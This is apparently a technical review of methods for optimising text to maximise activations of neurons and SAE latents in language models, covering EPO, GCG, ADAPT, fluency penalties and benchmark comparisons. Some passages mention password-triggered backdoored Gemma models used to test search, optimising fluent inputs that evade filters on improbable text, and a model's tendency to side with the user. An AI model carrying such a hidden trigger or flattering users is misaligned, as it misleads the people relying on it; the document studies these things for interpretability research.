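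Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token passages from the Pile had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They therefore treat optimised texts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average, as reasonably normal. A model that gave all 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a cross-entropy of 10.8 on any text. The average and the threshold only apply to short texts, because the first tokens of any passage are hard to predict and the average falls as the passage gets longer. If one text has 12 tokens and another has 36, it is not very meaningful to compare their cross-entropies.

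With the penalty, the quantity to maximise becomes

L(t) = f(t) − λ·CE(t),

where f(t) is the unit's activation and λ sets how much activation the search may give up for each unit of cross-entropy. Some papers minimise −f(t) + λ·CE(t) instead, which comes to the same thing. The formula that Graham and colleagues print has a sign error, since minimising it would reward improbable text, but they describe a larger λ as giving more fluent results.

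This objective is closely related to the distribution that Zhou and colleagues derived for images, in which an input's probability is proportional to p(x)·exp(βf(x)). For a text, the logarithm of this expression is βf(t) − n·CE(t). Dividing by β gives f(t) − (n/β)·CE(t), which is L with λ = n/β, so the text that maximises L is the most probable text under their distribution.

The formula does not determine λ. When recovering a question from an answer, Bayes' rule fixes the weight because both terms are probabilities. An activation is not a probability, so no such rule sets λ here, and the right value differs between units. One neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B has an activation of −0.11 on "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." Replacing the full stop with the fragment "m" raises the activation to 2.27 and increases perplexity only from 24.8 to 28.9. Other neurons reach a high activation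 only on very odd texts.

### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson and colleagues avoided choosing a single λ by searching with several at once. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), keeps a population of eight texts in eight slots. On Pythia-12B it ran as follows:

1. Fill the slots with random texts of 12 tokens, and give each slot its own λ. The weights run from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before.
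2. For each text, compute the gradient of L with the λ of its slot, and shortlist 512 tokens at each position. Because the gradient includes the penalty, the shortlist takes some account of fluency.
3. Make 32 copies of each text with one token swapped, as in GCG. This gives 256 new texts.
4. Run the model on all of them. For each slot, select the text with the highest L under that slot's λ.
5. Every 30 steps, restart. Draw a weight at random between 0.667 and 6, keep the text that scores best with it, and discard the others.
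6. After 300 steps, collect the texts for which the search found no alternative with both a higher activation and a lower cross-entropy. These form the Pareto frontier.

With one slot and λ = 0, this is ordinary GCG. In step 4 all slots choose from the same 256 texts, so an odd text found with a weak penalty can lead to a better text for a slot with a strong penalty. The same text can fill several slots, and results were much worse when Thompson and colleagues required eight different texts. A restart keeps only one text, which briefly worsens the frontier, but about ten steps later the texts were typically better at every level of fluency.

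The length of the shortlist also affects fluency. In the group's rough experience, shortlisting 32 tokens per position instead of 512 made the search converge faster but produced much less fluent texts. One likely reason is that the gradient seldom ranks the most natural word among the top 32. The group also found that computing the cross-entropy with a larger language model gave more understandable texts. That model has to share its vocabulary with the model under study so that both can process the same tokens.

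Neuron 2 in layer 12 shows what a frontier looks like. EPO found seven texts for it, listed here with the range of λ for which each scores highest:

| Text | Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Best for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 4.61 | 57.22 | 4.05 | above 0.87 |
| HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un | 4.95 | 84.56 | 4.44 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| MORESTON but has not escaped entirely un | 5.11 | 106.07 | 4.66 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
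| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 6.00 | 642.16 | 6.46 | 0.46 to 0.49 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest on was not entirely escaped un | 6.32 | 1,297.21 | 7.17 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.75 | 5,928.34 | 8.69 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
| WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.78 | 14,558.60 | 9.59 | below 0.03 |

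Comparing the text about "HELSTON" with the one about "WEabINGTON" shows where the ranges come from. The second has 1.83 more activation and 5.15 more cross-entropy, so the two have the same L when λ = 1.83 / 5.15, or about 0.36. Below that value, the extra activation outweighs the penalty and "WEabINGTON" scores higher. Above it, "HELSTON" does. Neither is the best of the seven texts at 0.36, because "Yet our own modest on" scores 3.74 there and the other two score about 3.3 to 3.4.

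All seven texts contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", which is probably the beginning of "unscathed". The openings vary, so the neuron probably doesn't respond specifically to Helston. The last two rows also show that a weak penalty can make the text less perplexing by changing a token that hardly affects the activation. Replacing "ab" with "ST" lowers the activation by 0.03 and cuts the perplexity by more than half. From the top of the table to the bottom, the activation rises by 47 per cent and the perplexity by a factor of about 250.

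The spacing of the weights suits some units better than others. For this neuron, every λ above 0.87 selects the first text, so that text fills four of the eight slots. A unit with activations in the hundreds would have the opposite problem, since even a weight of 10 might be too small to affect the choice much. Thompson and colleagues designed their weights for targets about as large as the cross-entropy, and warn that other targets need different weights or rescaling.

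A frontier also varies by chance from run to run. In the 60 runs on the "for example" neuron, the highest activation among texts with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. Much of the progress late in a run was among the more fluent texts, so stopping early can make a unit look as if it responds only to gibberish.

### Changing several words at once

The penalty on improbable text makes it even harder for single-token swaps to produce a word that spans two tokens, because half the word is improbable and does not help activate the unit. Graham and colleagues therefore pause EPO at intervals and have another model rewrite larger parts of the text.

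EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o to suggest new texts during the search. Every 50 steps, GPT-4o receives the current texts, ranked by activation, and writes new ones. Its instructions are to write grammatical paraphrases of the best texts, at least one close imitation of the top one, and some texts that test different guesses about what excites the unit. EPO adds the new texts to the population and continues its gradient-guided search. GPT-4o receives no description of the unit, so it has to infer the pattern from the texts EPO has found.

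A weaker assistant model can produce more fluent text. On the stories in which the search rewrites one sentence to change the model's next word, GPT-4o-mini brought the average cross-entropy down to 5.38, compared with 8.46 for GPT-4o. However, the target's score rose less, by 1.71 instead of 2.18. Graham and colleagues found that the smaller model wrote natural sentences but stuck less closely than GPT-4o to the odd texts it was told to imitate.

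Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model, to replace many of the tokens in the text. LLaDA was trained to restore tokens hidden at random positions, so it can fill a gap using the words on both sides. EPO-Inpainting first freezes the quarter of the tokens on which the unit is most active. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25 per cent, to preserve some of the grammar, and LLaDA fills in the rest. In a text of 36 tokens, this replaces about 20.

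The method needs a unit that has an activation at each token, and it assumes that the tokens with the highest activations are the ones worth keeping. This is reasonable for a latent that responds to a single word. But if a unit responds to context, its activation may peak on a token that matters little in itself, while the earlier words that caused the peak have low activations. In the texts about escaping, for example, the program might freeze "un" and allow "escaped" to change. Measuring the new text would reveal the drop in activation, but that attempt would have been wasted.

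Both variants did better than plain EPO on most SAE latents, and neither is much slower. Based on Graham and colleagues' timings, LLaDA adds about 3 per cent to the running time and GPT-4o about 13 per cent.

A still simpler method is to start from a readable text. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to find short texts that make a model less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. They computed a direction from examples with and without this behaviour, then searched for texts that move the activations away from it. Starting from random tokens, the search produced texts such as "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher". Starting from "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary.", it produced "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet". The model sided with the user in 69 per cent of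 cases with the original phrase and 56 per cent with the optimised one, where 50 per cent would mean no bias. The optimised phrase is easier to read than the text found from random tokens, but "if necessary" was already in the starting text, so its presence doesn't prove that it has anything to do with the direction.

The penalty may not be enough without a good starting point. Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran GCG with a penalty on 371 questions, starting from random tokens, and its results were still noticeably less natural than the real questions. They did better with a sampler that started from a question written by a second model, trained to work backwards from answers. At each step the sampler proposes to replace, insert or delete a token. It tends to accept changes that make the question and answer together more probable, but sometimes accepts worse ones, which helps it leave dead ends.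 The sampled questions were the most fluent of all, though slightly less likely to produce the right answer than the real ones. This approach would be harder to apply to a unit, because nobody has a ready-made model that works backwards from an activation to a text.

### How well cross-entropy measures fluency

Graham and colleagues checked cross-entropy against human judgement. Five people rated 80 sentences written for the story task, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 for incoherent to 5 for perfectly natural. The raters agreed closely. The rank correlation between their average rating and negative cross-entropy was ρ = 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

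This is strong evidence that cross-entropy can separate natural sentences from broken ones. The sample made the task fairly easy, though, because it mixed GPT-4o's sentences with EPO's often ungrammatical output. It included no GCG texts, so it doesn't show whether cross-entropy can rank different kinds of gibberish.

However, more probable text is not always better. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports human ratings, from 1 to 5, of the quality of text generated in several ways. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, received the lowest average rating, 2.00, compared with 3.26 for human writing. This doesn't contradict the result of Graham and colleagues, because quality is a broader notion than fluency.

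Language models also assign high probability to repetition. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that repeating a whole text two, three or four times lowered its perplexity. In a small set of examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and one with very simple words and grammar had the lowest perplexities. The text with the highest perplexity was short and well formed, and used "carrot" in an unusual way to describe a sound. A search with a strong penalty will therefore drift towards repetition and generic sentences. It will also avoid rare words and misspellings, even when the unit responds to exactly those.

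Research on text generation offers an explanation. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes a "likelihood trap", in which people generally prefer more probable sentences but rate the most probable ones surprisingly low. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) finds that good text is about as surprising as a model expects text to be on average. Interesting sentences usually contain a few words that are hard to predict. It would therefore make more sense to aim for the cross-entropy of ordinary text than for the lowest possible value.

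Some methods already do something like this. ADAPT's penalty has a threshold, so a text gains nothing from becoming more predictable once it is fluent enough. Graham and colleagues keep the penalty unchanged but discard results with a cross-entropy outside the range from 3 to 9. The lower limit removes most repetition. The upper limit is generous, at a perplexity of about 8,100. The text about "WESTINGTON" and "hardware" would pass with a cross-entropy of 8.69, although the comparison is loose because that figure comes from a different model and a shorter text.

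### Whether readable text is easier to interpret

Graham and colleagues give four reasons for wanting fluent texts. Such texts are more likely to occur when people use the model and harder to detect as artificial, which matters to someone looking for inputs that trigger harmful behaviour. They should also reveal more about how the model works and represent patterns that apply to other texts. Only the last two reasons concern interpreting a unit, and Graham and colleagues assume them without testing them on readers.

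Some indirect evidence suggests that gibberish affects a model differently from ordinary text. Melamed and colleagues could tell optimised strings from ordinary sentences with high accuracy from a small number of the model's activations. A string might therefore excite a unit in a way that no normal text does. But when they set the most distinctive activations to zero, the model's predictions changed by similar amounts for both kinds of text, which is evidence against gibberish relying on a separate mechanism. The strings were also optimised to affect the model's predictions rather than to excite single units.

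Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency is needed. People who attack chatbots want fluent text partly because some systems block improbable input, but interpretability experiments don't block any input. An attack can also succeed in several ways, whereas maximising a chosen latent's activation already specifies which part of the model the text must affect. Cardoso and colleagues tested two ways a fluency penalty might still be useful.

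A penalty on unreadable text hindered the search when GCG was tested on 50 mostly difficult latents from the last layers of Gemma 2 2B. The test checked whether a penalty could help by keeping the search away from gibberish that leads to no further improvement. GCG ran with the penalty's weight, λ, set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and larger values led to lower activations across the whole set. The penalty applied throughout the run, whereas the one in ADAPT stays weak until late.

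A penalty might also make the results easier to interpret, even at some cost in activation. To test this, Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author of the paper, rate texts for 60 latents. They used the same 50 latents and added 10 for which the search had beaten the best corpus example. For each latent, the raters saw three texts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with λ = 1, and one from ADAPT. They also saw an explanation of the latent, written by the authors, and its strongest corpus examples. Some latents mainly make the model predict a certain word, so each text came with the model's three most likely next tokens. The ratings had the following meanings:

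| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No visible pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, otherwise uninterpretable |
| 3 | Pattern understandable with the explanation, but not from the text alone |
| 4 | Pattern clear, but different from the examples, for instance in another language |
| 5 | Pattern obvious and matching the examples |

The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.650 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For plain GCG, activation and rating correlated at r = 0.645. Nearly all texts that beat the best corpus example were interpretable, even though they would normally be considered gibberish, while the ratings of weaker texts were harder to predict. With λ = 1, the average rating did not change significantly, although the ratings moved slightly towards the middle of the scale. ADAPT's texts were rated clearly higher than those from either GCG setting.

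A high activation can make up for a lack of grammar. On the "for example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues reached an activation of 10.16 with a text that ends in `Thedate*KKril%). example,` and 7.34 with the natural phrase "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example". The last word of both is "example", so a reader who notices it learns much the same from either.

The ratings don't settle the disagreement, because the raters already knew what each latent responds to. Someone who has just read that a latent responds to magnets can find the magnet in a messy string. A researcher studying an unfamiliar unit has the harder task of working out the pattern from the string alone. Both groups could be right if fluency helps people guess an unknown pattern but not recognise a known one.

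The penalty may also have been too small to matter much. At λ = 1, reducing the cross-entropy from 9 to 4 improves the objective as much as adding 5 points of activation. That is most of the activation of a neuron that peaks near 7, but only 5 per cent for a latent that reaches 100. Cardoso and colleagues used the same λ for every latent, and the latents came from the layers where activations tend to be highest. Larger values of λ had a stronger effect on the search, but the raters saw no texts produced with them.

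The penalty may have helped even though the average rating didn't change. Ratings rise with activation, so a penalty that only reduced activation should have lowered them. Greater fluency may have made up for the loss, which would also fit the slight move towards the middle. ADAPT's success isn't clear evidence for or against fluency, because ADAPT applies its own penalty near the end and also reaches higher activations.

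A fair test would scale λ to each latent's usual activation and compare fluent and garbled texts with the same activation. Participants would see only the texts, write down what they think the latent responds to, and then predict its activation on new passages. It would also help to separate latents that respond to single words from those that respond to context. Fluency is most likely to help with the latter, because ten garbled tokens can hardly convey a tone of voice or a line of argument, whereas a single word is easy to spot in any string.

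## Testing whether the search succeeded

Comparing fluent texts with garbled ones only makes sense if the search worked well in both cases, and we can't judge that from the texts alone. A search returns a text whether or not it has found the maximum. If that text has an activation of 12, the unit's maximum is at least 12, but it could be 13 or 130.

### What we can check exactly

We can find the true maximum only for very short texts. On the smallest GPT-2, trying every one-token text took about two seconds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts, and trying them all at the same speed would take about 10³⁵ years.

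A cleverer method probably can't avoid this in general. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that take a text and output one number. The problem is to decide whether any text brings that number up to a given threshold. They proved that this problem is NP-complete for texts of limited length and the classes of transformer they considered. Running the model on a given text is an easy way to check whether it reaches the threshold, but nobody knows a method that settles every case in a reasonable time. Without a limit on length, no algorithm can settle every case. These proofs concern the hardest networks in each class and use a simplified form of attention, so a particular neuron in Gemma could be easier.

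The program can, however, check one position at a time. It keeps nine tokens of a ten-token text fixed and runs the model with each of the 50,000 tokens in the remaining position. Doing this for all ten positions takes 500,000 runs and shows whether any single swap would raise the activation. A text can pass this test and still be far from the best. In the invented example of the walrus unit, "grey seal" passes with an activation of 2, although "wal rus" reaches 9.

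Another way to test a search is to give it a problem with a known answer. Graham and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, which was "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They then searched for texts that raised the scores of wrong answers. EPO recovered the one-word password in 5.1 per cent of cases and GCG in 2.5 per cent, and neither recovered a longer one. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the search getting no reward until the whole password is in place. The test is harsher than it needs to be, because a search can find other texts that lead to wrong answers and so do well on its objective without the password. One of EPO's texts was an instruction to name an alphabet and all its letters, which distracted the model from the question.

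### Measuring against a reference

Since the maximum is unknown, researchers compare the optimised text with other texts. The most common reference is the best corpus example. Cardoso and colleagues derive two measures from corpus examples. The activation ratio is

activation of the optimised text / activation of the best corpus example,

so a ratio above 1 means that the search beat the corpus. The activation rank is the place that the optimised text would take among the top 15 corpus examples, after the removal of duplicates. Rank 1 beats them all, and rank 16 loses to them all.

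Thompson and colleagues also used a measure that needs no corpus. They ran the model on 1,024 texts of random tokens, computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations, and expressed an activation a as

z = (a − μ) / σ,

its distance from random text in standard deviations. If activations on random texts followed a normal distribution, reaching z = 7.5 by chance would take about 30 trillion random texts.

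An invented latent shows how the size of the corpus affects these measures. The optimised text has an activation of 19, and random texts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. In a small corpus, the best examples have activations of 20, 18 and 17. A larger corpus adds two more, with activations of 24 and 21:

| Measure | Small corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Best corpus example | 20 | 24 |
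| Activation ratio | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Activation rank | 2 | 4 |
| Distance from random text | 9 | 9 |

The optimised text is the same in both columns. Adding text to a corpus can only raise its highest activation or leave it unchanged, so the ratio and the rank can only get worse or stay the same. The distance from random text avoids this problem, but it suits directions better than SAE latents. A selective latent may have zero activation on all 1,024 random texts, which makes the standard deviation zero.

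De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, measured how much a larger corpus helps. Their targets were whole activation vectors that the model Qwen3.6-27B had produced at single positions in real texts. They looked for other texts whose activations pointed in the same direction, and scored them by cosine after subtracting the average activation. The best match in the corpus improved steadily:

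| Tokens in the corpus | 1.25 million | 2.5 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of the best match | 0.497 | 0.522 | 0.546 | 0.572 |

Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025 to the baseline, with no sign of levelling off, so a corpus larger than 10 million tokens would give a harder baseline.

Published comparisons use corpora of very different sizes. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied EPO to the GPT-2 latent for legalisation and beat every corpus example on the first attempt. Their corpus had about 3 million tokens (24,576 passages of 128 tokens), while Thompson and colleagues, who studied neurons, searched 500 million. A latent that is active on one token in 100,000 would be active about 30 times in the smaller corpus and 5,000 times in the larger one, so its strongest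 example in the smaller corpus would be much easier to beat.

The activations of the reference and the optimised text must also be measured the same way. Graham and colleagues divided every activation by the highest one in the latent's corpus examples, so no corpus example should score above 1. But corpus examples for two kinds of latent scored as high as 11 and 35, presumably because the stored maximum and the new measurement used different amounts of context or different scales. This mismatch doesn't affect comparisons between two methods on the same latent, because both activations are divided by the same number, but it makes the average ratios hard to trust. A few extreme latents can also distort an average. EPO's average ratio was 3.1, but single texts reached 27. The median, or the share of latents with a ratio above 1, would be more informative.

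### Early comparisons with corpus search

Thompson and colleagues made the first detailed comparison on the "for example" neuron of Pythia-12B. They compared the texts from 60 runs of EPO with the 64 passages that most strongly activated the neuron in 500 million tokens of the Pile. The optimised texts produced higher activations even at equal fluency. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is typical of ordinary 12-token passages, the difference was 1 to 1.5.

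The number of runs matters for this result. The best of the 60 runs reached 10.2, but the weakest reached only 2.4, which is too low to show the neuron's connection with examples. Someone who did only the weakest run could not have known that much higher activations were possible.

The outcome was different for random directions, where Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with the best passages from 100 million tokens. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest activations. When they counted only optimised texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus passages had slightly higher activations. This comparison slightly favoured the corpus, because the limit did not apply to its passages and a small share of them would have exceeded it. The search may also be able to exaggerate a neuron's theme, as in "i.e. for example", while a random direction may have no theme to exaggerate.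 Thompson and colleagues did not test this explanation.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that corpus search clearly outperformed GCG and EPO. They ran GCG and EPO once for each of 64 targets, with texts of 32 tokens and about 76,000 candidate texts per target. GCG beat the best corpus match from 10 million tokens on 20 per cent of the targets, and EPO did so on 12 per cent. The average cosines were 0.39 for GCG, 0.40 for EPO and 0.56 for corpus search.

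Several features of this test favoured the corpus. Each target came from ordinary text, so similar ordinary text was likely to match it well. Each method had only one random starting text. The searches also maximised the plain cosine, without subtracting the average activation, which is a slightly different score from the one used in the comparison. GCG was ahead of EPO by 0.034 on the plain cosine, but the two were level after the subtraction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run GCG or EPO on SAE latents in this comparison, so it doesn't show how well they work there.

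### Two benchmarks with opposite rankings

Two larger benchmarks compare search methods on SAE latents. ContextBench has 205 latents from the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues picked them by hand to cover three properties: how often a latent is active, how many different words activate it, and whether its activation is concentrated on one token or spread over a passage. They left out the very rarest latents, those active on less than 0.001 per cent of tokens. For each latent, they took the highest activation that a method reached with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The table gives the share of latents on which the method in the row beat the one in the column:

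| ContextBench | GCG | GPT-4o | Corpus examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 92.4% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 93.7% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 92.4% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GCG | – | 82.1% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o received a description of the latent and its corpus examples, and wrote new texts meant to activate the latent. It had no access to the model's activations.

The percentages probably describe fewer latents than the 205 in the benchmark. The appendix gives almost the same figures and states that they cover only the 102 Gemma latents. GCG produced a text in the required cross-entropy range for only 80 of these. The 92.4 per cent win rate therefore seems to be based on about 80 latents, with the rest excluded instead of counted as losses for GCG.

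Cardoso and colleagues used 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers between layer 3 and layer 25. They sorted latents by the same three properties, but computed the properties from Neuronpedia's data instead of judging them by hand. They compared raw activations with no limit on cross-entropy:

| Cardoso and colleagues | GCG | Beam search | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
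| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| Beam search | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

ADAPT's consistent lead over GCG is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻²⁸). But a win rate doesn't measure whether either method succeeded. If the best corpus example has an activation of 100, ADAPT wins with 30 against 20 even though both searches failed. Cardoso and colleagues therefore also used the activation rank and set the threshold for success at rank 5, which they admit is arbitrary. There were many latents on which only ADAPT succeeded and few on which only GCG did.

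The two benchmarks disagree about EPO and GCG. In ContextBench, EPO beats GCG on 92.4 per cent of latents, while in the other benchmark GCG beats EPO on 63.2 per cent. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | ContextBench | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on cross-entropy | 3 to 9 | None |
| Text length | 36 tokens | 10 tokens (8 to 15 for EPO) |
| Steps | 150 | 50 |
| Separate GCG searches per latent | 3 | 6 |
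| Separate EPO searches per latent | 3 | 1 |
| Texts in each EPO population | 8 | 6 |

The limit on cross-entropy helps EPO because EPO optimises for fluency and GCG does not. In ContextBench, 754 of EPO's 838 texts fell within the limit, but only 124 of GCG's 306 did. The most strongly activating garbled texts from GCG therefore didn't count. Cardoso and colleagues counted every text, so EPO gained no benefit from optimising for fluency.

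The limit can't fully explain EPO's lead, however, because EPO was also ahead in ContextBench without the limit. Its average activation ratio across all texts was 3.33, compared with 2.18 for GCG, even though EPO's average includes the fluent but weaker texts it returns by design.

The number of separate attempts probably matters more. Cardoso and colleagues ran six independent GCG searches and kept the best result. Their EPO also worked on six texts, but these belonged to one population, and such a population soon fills with variants of a single text. They note that this compares the best of six attempts with something close to one. In ContextBench, both methods had three attempts, but EPO worked on eight texts at a time and GCG on one, so EPO probably tested about eight times as many candidates.

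Even within ContextBench, the ranking of GCG and EPO depends on the objective. When Graham and colleagues maximised the mean activation over all tokens, with the same limit on cross-entropy, GCG beat EPO on 68.4 per cent of latents. They don't explain the reversal. Repeating a word may raise the mean activation and also lower the cross-entropy, which would make GCG's texts predictable even without a penalty on cross-entropy. Neither benchmark shows that either method is better in general, and nobody has yet varied the number of attempts, the number of candidates and the cross-entropy limit separately.

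### Comparing methods with different numbers of attempts

When two methods have had different numbers of attempts, it is possible to correct for this without running anything again. De Schamphelaere and colleagues use a formula that estimates how good the best of k attempts would be on average, given the results of n attempts. With the results sorted from lowest to highest as s₁, …, sₙ, the estimate is

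Σⱼ sⱼ · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero if b is greater than a. Suppose that four searches reached activations of 2, 5, 6 and 10. The best of them is 10, but a single search would reach 5.75 on average, and the best of two would reach (5 · 1 + 6 · 2 + 10 · 3) / 6, or about 7.8. If a rival method had only one attempt and reached 7, the fair comparison is with 5.75 instead of 10.

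Further attempts help with some units much more than with others. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write texts that activate a given direction, and used it to make 64 attempts for each of 512 SAE latents. A single attempt beat the best corpus example 14 per cent of the time, the best of 8 attempts 31 per cent, and the best of 64 attempts 46 per cent. If every latent had the same 14 per cent chance at each attempt, the best of 8 would have beaten the corpus 70 per cent of the time. The actual figure is less than half that because the successes are concentrated on the easier latents.

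Rarely active latents were the hardest to activate. For the rarest quarter, the best of 64 attempts typically reached only 37 per cent of the activation of the best corpus example. For the other three quarters, it roughly equalled that example. The attempts came from a trained generator, so these figures may not carry over to GCG or EPO. They are still a reason to report results for rare latents separately, especially since ContextBench left out the very rarest.

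### A procedure for a single unit

The following steps are enough to tell whether a search on one unit has probably worked.

1. Run several searches from different starting texts, and write down the final activation of each. Even GCG searches from the same starting text often end far apart, so a small gap between two methods on one latent may be luck. If one search in two finds a good text, five searches will find at least one with a probability of over 95 per cent. If only one in ten does, it takes 29.

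2. Turn the best text into ordinary characters, split it into tokens again, and run the model on the result. The search works directly on tokens, and a tokeniser may divide the printed text differently, in which case the activation can disappear. De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoided this by rejecting such candidates during the search.

3. Find the best corpus example and measure it with the same program, at the same token position and with the same opening markers. Report the size of the corpus along with the activation ratio. If the corpus example wins, the search has certainly missed the maximum, and the example is a good starting text for another attempt.

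4. Report the cross-entropy of the optimised text, the length of the text, and the model that computed it. It helps to give two results: the highest activation overall and the highest one below a stated limit. Readers can then compare the search with methods that care about fluency and with methods that don't.

5. Look for signs of a failed run. The clearest are an activation that never left zero, one that was still rising when the search stopped, and separate searches that ended at very different activations. Odd word fragments are another warning. In a text for a latent that responds to repeated tokens, Shabalin and colleagues found the fragment "shenan", which wasn't repeated. They suspected that the search had picked it because the latent's direction raises the model's score for that token as the next word. A text that repeats one word is harder to judge, since this is a common dead end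 but also the right answer for a latent that responds to that word. Replacing the repeated words one at a time and measuring the activation after each change shows which of them the unit needs.

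## What optimised text has shown about particular units

Even when several searches agree on a text, we still have to work out which parts of it excite the unit. We can do this for any text with the replacement test used for repeated words. Without that test, we could easily base a theory on a word that the search left in place by accident.

### Finding the tokens that matter

Thompson and colleagues automated the test. At each position, their program uses the gradient to choose 32 substitute tokens, runs the model with each one, and records the largest and the smallest drop in activation. Suppose that an invented unit has an activation of 8 on "old maps, for example":

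| Token replaced | Lowest activation | Highest activation | Largest drop | Smallest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maps | 7.5 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| for | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| example | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The word "maps" is filler, since no substitute changes the activation much. A word like "for" has to come before "example", but it need not be "for" itself, because one substitute lowers the activation by only 1. The word "example" is essential, because even the best substitute lowers the activation by 6. If any substitute raised the activation, the search would have stopped too early.

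The gradient selects substitutes that are predicted to raise the activation, so the largest drop is probably an underestimate. Adding a few random tokens to the 32 would correct this.

The test gave different patterns for neurons at different depths of Pythia-12B. A layer 2 neuron depended on tokens near the end of its text, which ended in "agencies. In Chap". The layer 12 neuron that responds to "not escaped entirely un" also depended on earlier words. Earlier context mattered even more for a layer 17 neuron, whose text was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or".

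The texts on an EPO frontier often differ by a single token, so they provide some of these comparisons for free. For neuron 5 in layer 27, one text was "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m", with an activation of 2.27. Other texts on the same frontier show the effect of three changes to it:

| Change | New activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "m" becomes a full stop | −0.11 | −2.38 |
| "get" becomes "win" | 2.66 | +0.39 |
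| "best" becomes "surprise" | 3.02 | +0.75 |

The neuron's strongest text, "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m", reached 4.59. The final "m" is easy to dismiss as noise, but it matters far more than either of the other two words. These texts might suggest that the neuron responds to predictions about who will win, and the small gain from "win" fits that guess, but any explanation of the neuron has to start with the "m".

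Single swaps can also miss tokens that matter. Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 on any text that contains "i.e." or "example". If a text contains both, replacing either one leaves the activation at 6, so both look like filler. Replacing both lowers the activation, which shows that a high activation requires at least one of them. Optimised texts often contain several triggers, so some double replacements are worth trying.

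### Themes that the corpus examples missed

*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* reports an early case, in which the unit is the caption network's score for "race" as the next word. The highest-scoring five-word passage in the corpus was "finish line at a horse", which suggests horse racing and had an activation of 9.45. The optimised text, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32. The paper concludes that the unit responds to both horse racing and motorbike racing, and that corpus search had revealed only horse racing.

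The conclusion is plausible, since "race" is a likely word in both settings. However, the text contains two words about horses and only one about motorbikes, so "motocycles" could be filler. Replacing it with an unrelated word would show whether it matters. The search also seems to have found a different grammatical use of "race" along with a different sport, since the word is a noun after "a horse" but a verb after "they" at the end of the text.

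Graham and colleagues report a similar case from their benchmark of SAE latents. The corpus examples for one latent suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants reached higher activations with texts about famous people from the past.

The corpus may have been misleading here simply because it mentions one group more often than the other. Suppose a latent responds equally to recent and older celebrities, but the corpus mentions recent ones 50 times as often. About 98 per cent of the latent's strongest examples would then be about recent celebrities, and a list of twenty might include no older ones. A search that builds its own text doesn't depend on these frequencies in the same way. We could check whether the older names themselves raise the activation by changing only the name in the optimised sentence.

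A second run sometimes suggests a broader interpretation of a unit. In 2024, researchers ran EPO on latents from the chat version of the first Gemma 2B model. One latent seemed to respond to "Hmm". One of its optimised texts contained "hmm", but another contained several different exclamations, so the latent probably responds to more than that one word.

### Whether a unit uses grammar

Corpus search can make a unit look as if it responds to grammar when it doesn't, because nearly all the passages in a corpus are grammatical. A search without a fluency penalty can drop the grammar if the unit has no use for it. The caption network was a good place to test this, because it has both next-word and visual units:

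| Unit | Best corpus text | Activation | Optimised text | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| Next word "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |
| Next word "windshield" | the view through a car | 10.42 | logging jeep watch through cracked | 14.87 |
| Visual unit 657 | fighter jet flying in formation | 31.25 | propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight | 37.82 |
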